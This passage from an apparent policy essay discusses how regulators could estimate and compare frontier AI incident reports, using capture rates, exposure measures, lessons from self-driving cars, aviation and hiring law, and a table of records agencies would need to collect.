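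In that case the method overstates how much companies report. It could instead understate reporting if developers don't bother to report what the newspapers have already covered. The counts are also so small that, even if the lists were independent, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

Changes in these estimates over time may be more reliable than the estimated total. Suppose the next year developers report 15 incidents, outsiders find 12, and 9 are on both lists. The estimated capture rate rises to 9 / 12 = 75%, and the estimated total is still 15 / 0.75 = 20. If internal incidents are about as common and as well hidden as before, the increase in reports would reflect better reporting, not worse safety.

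Only someone with access to the confidential reports can match the two lists. Cal OES could, since it accepts reports from both developers and the public. News coverage could supply more, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, already runs software that collects AI incidents from the press. But both lists would have to use the same definition, and the legal definition is so narrow that each list might be nearly empty. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, which would routinely produce two lists.

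### Which lessons carry over from cars and hiring

AI incident counts will mean little without a measure of exposure, such as the hours that AI agents worked, just as crash counts mean little without mileage. Lin and colleagues propose that anyone comparing deployed AI systems first write an "evaluation contract" that states the ability in question, the outcome measured, the exposure, the conditions of use, how the data were produced and what is being compared. A regulator could ask for one before publishing any ranking of developers.

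Unlike self-driving cars, though, AI agents working inside a company have no outside witnesses and no benchmark comparable to human drivers. California could also suspend Cruise's permits, whereas the three state laws give regulators no permit to withdraw. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which would give reports more serious consequences. That power could also make companies more reluctant to report, as the contrast between Cruise and Pony.ai suggests.

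Aviation has dealt with that reluctance by having someone other than the regulator collect the reports. The US space agency, NASA, collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Bommasani and colleagues find that reporting works better when safe harbors protect those who report, and when companies and regulators both want to prevent the event. A similar system for minor AI failures could give researchers the larger number of reports they need.

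New York City's hiring law showed that employers will use any discretion over whether a rule applies to them, and that a regulator who waits for complaints learns very little. Both lessons apply to frontier AI. But New York City has too many employers for anyone to know which ones use a covered tool, while there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could call them all in a day. Null compliance, where no one can tell what a missing document means, should therefore be much easier to resolve for frontier AI.

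### What regulators would have to record

Most of these studies depend on information that agencies don't yet collect.

| Record | What researchers could do with it |
|---|---|
| Dates on which each incident happened and the developer found, reported and fixed it | Test whether shorter deadlines lead to faster repairs |
| Hours of work by AI agents, inside and outside the company | Turn counts into rates |
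| Model version and verified training compute | Compare models above and below the threshold |
| Incidents that a developer considered and decided not to report, with its reasons | See whether a fall in reports comes from a narrower reading of the law |
| Reports from the public, matched to developers' reports | Estimate the capture rate |
| Every version of each framework and release report | Count commitments before and after a law |

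Agencies could release a capture rate or a rate per million hours without publishing the reports themselves, and combine several states or years so that readers can't identify a company. They could also let approved researchers study the records under confidentiality rules.

When regulators change a definition, they should also keep counting reports under the old one. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow set of incidents and revising it in light of the reports. This is sensible, but it makes one year hard to compare with the next. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control over a model. The summary does not mention the death or injury that the state laws require. If Congress passed the bill in that form, reports could jump in the first year with no change in safety. Regulators could keep the years comparable with little extra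 work by marking the reports that also meet the old definition.

Reporting duties in New York and Illinois begin on January 1, 2027. When large developers register, officials could ask each of them how many incidents it had in 2026, including those that hurt nobody. Some companies will have kept poor records, but asking later would produce even less reliable answers, because memories fade and logs get lost.
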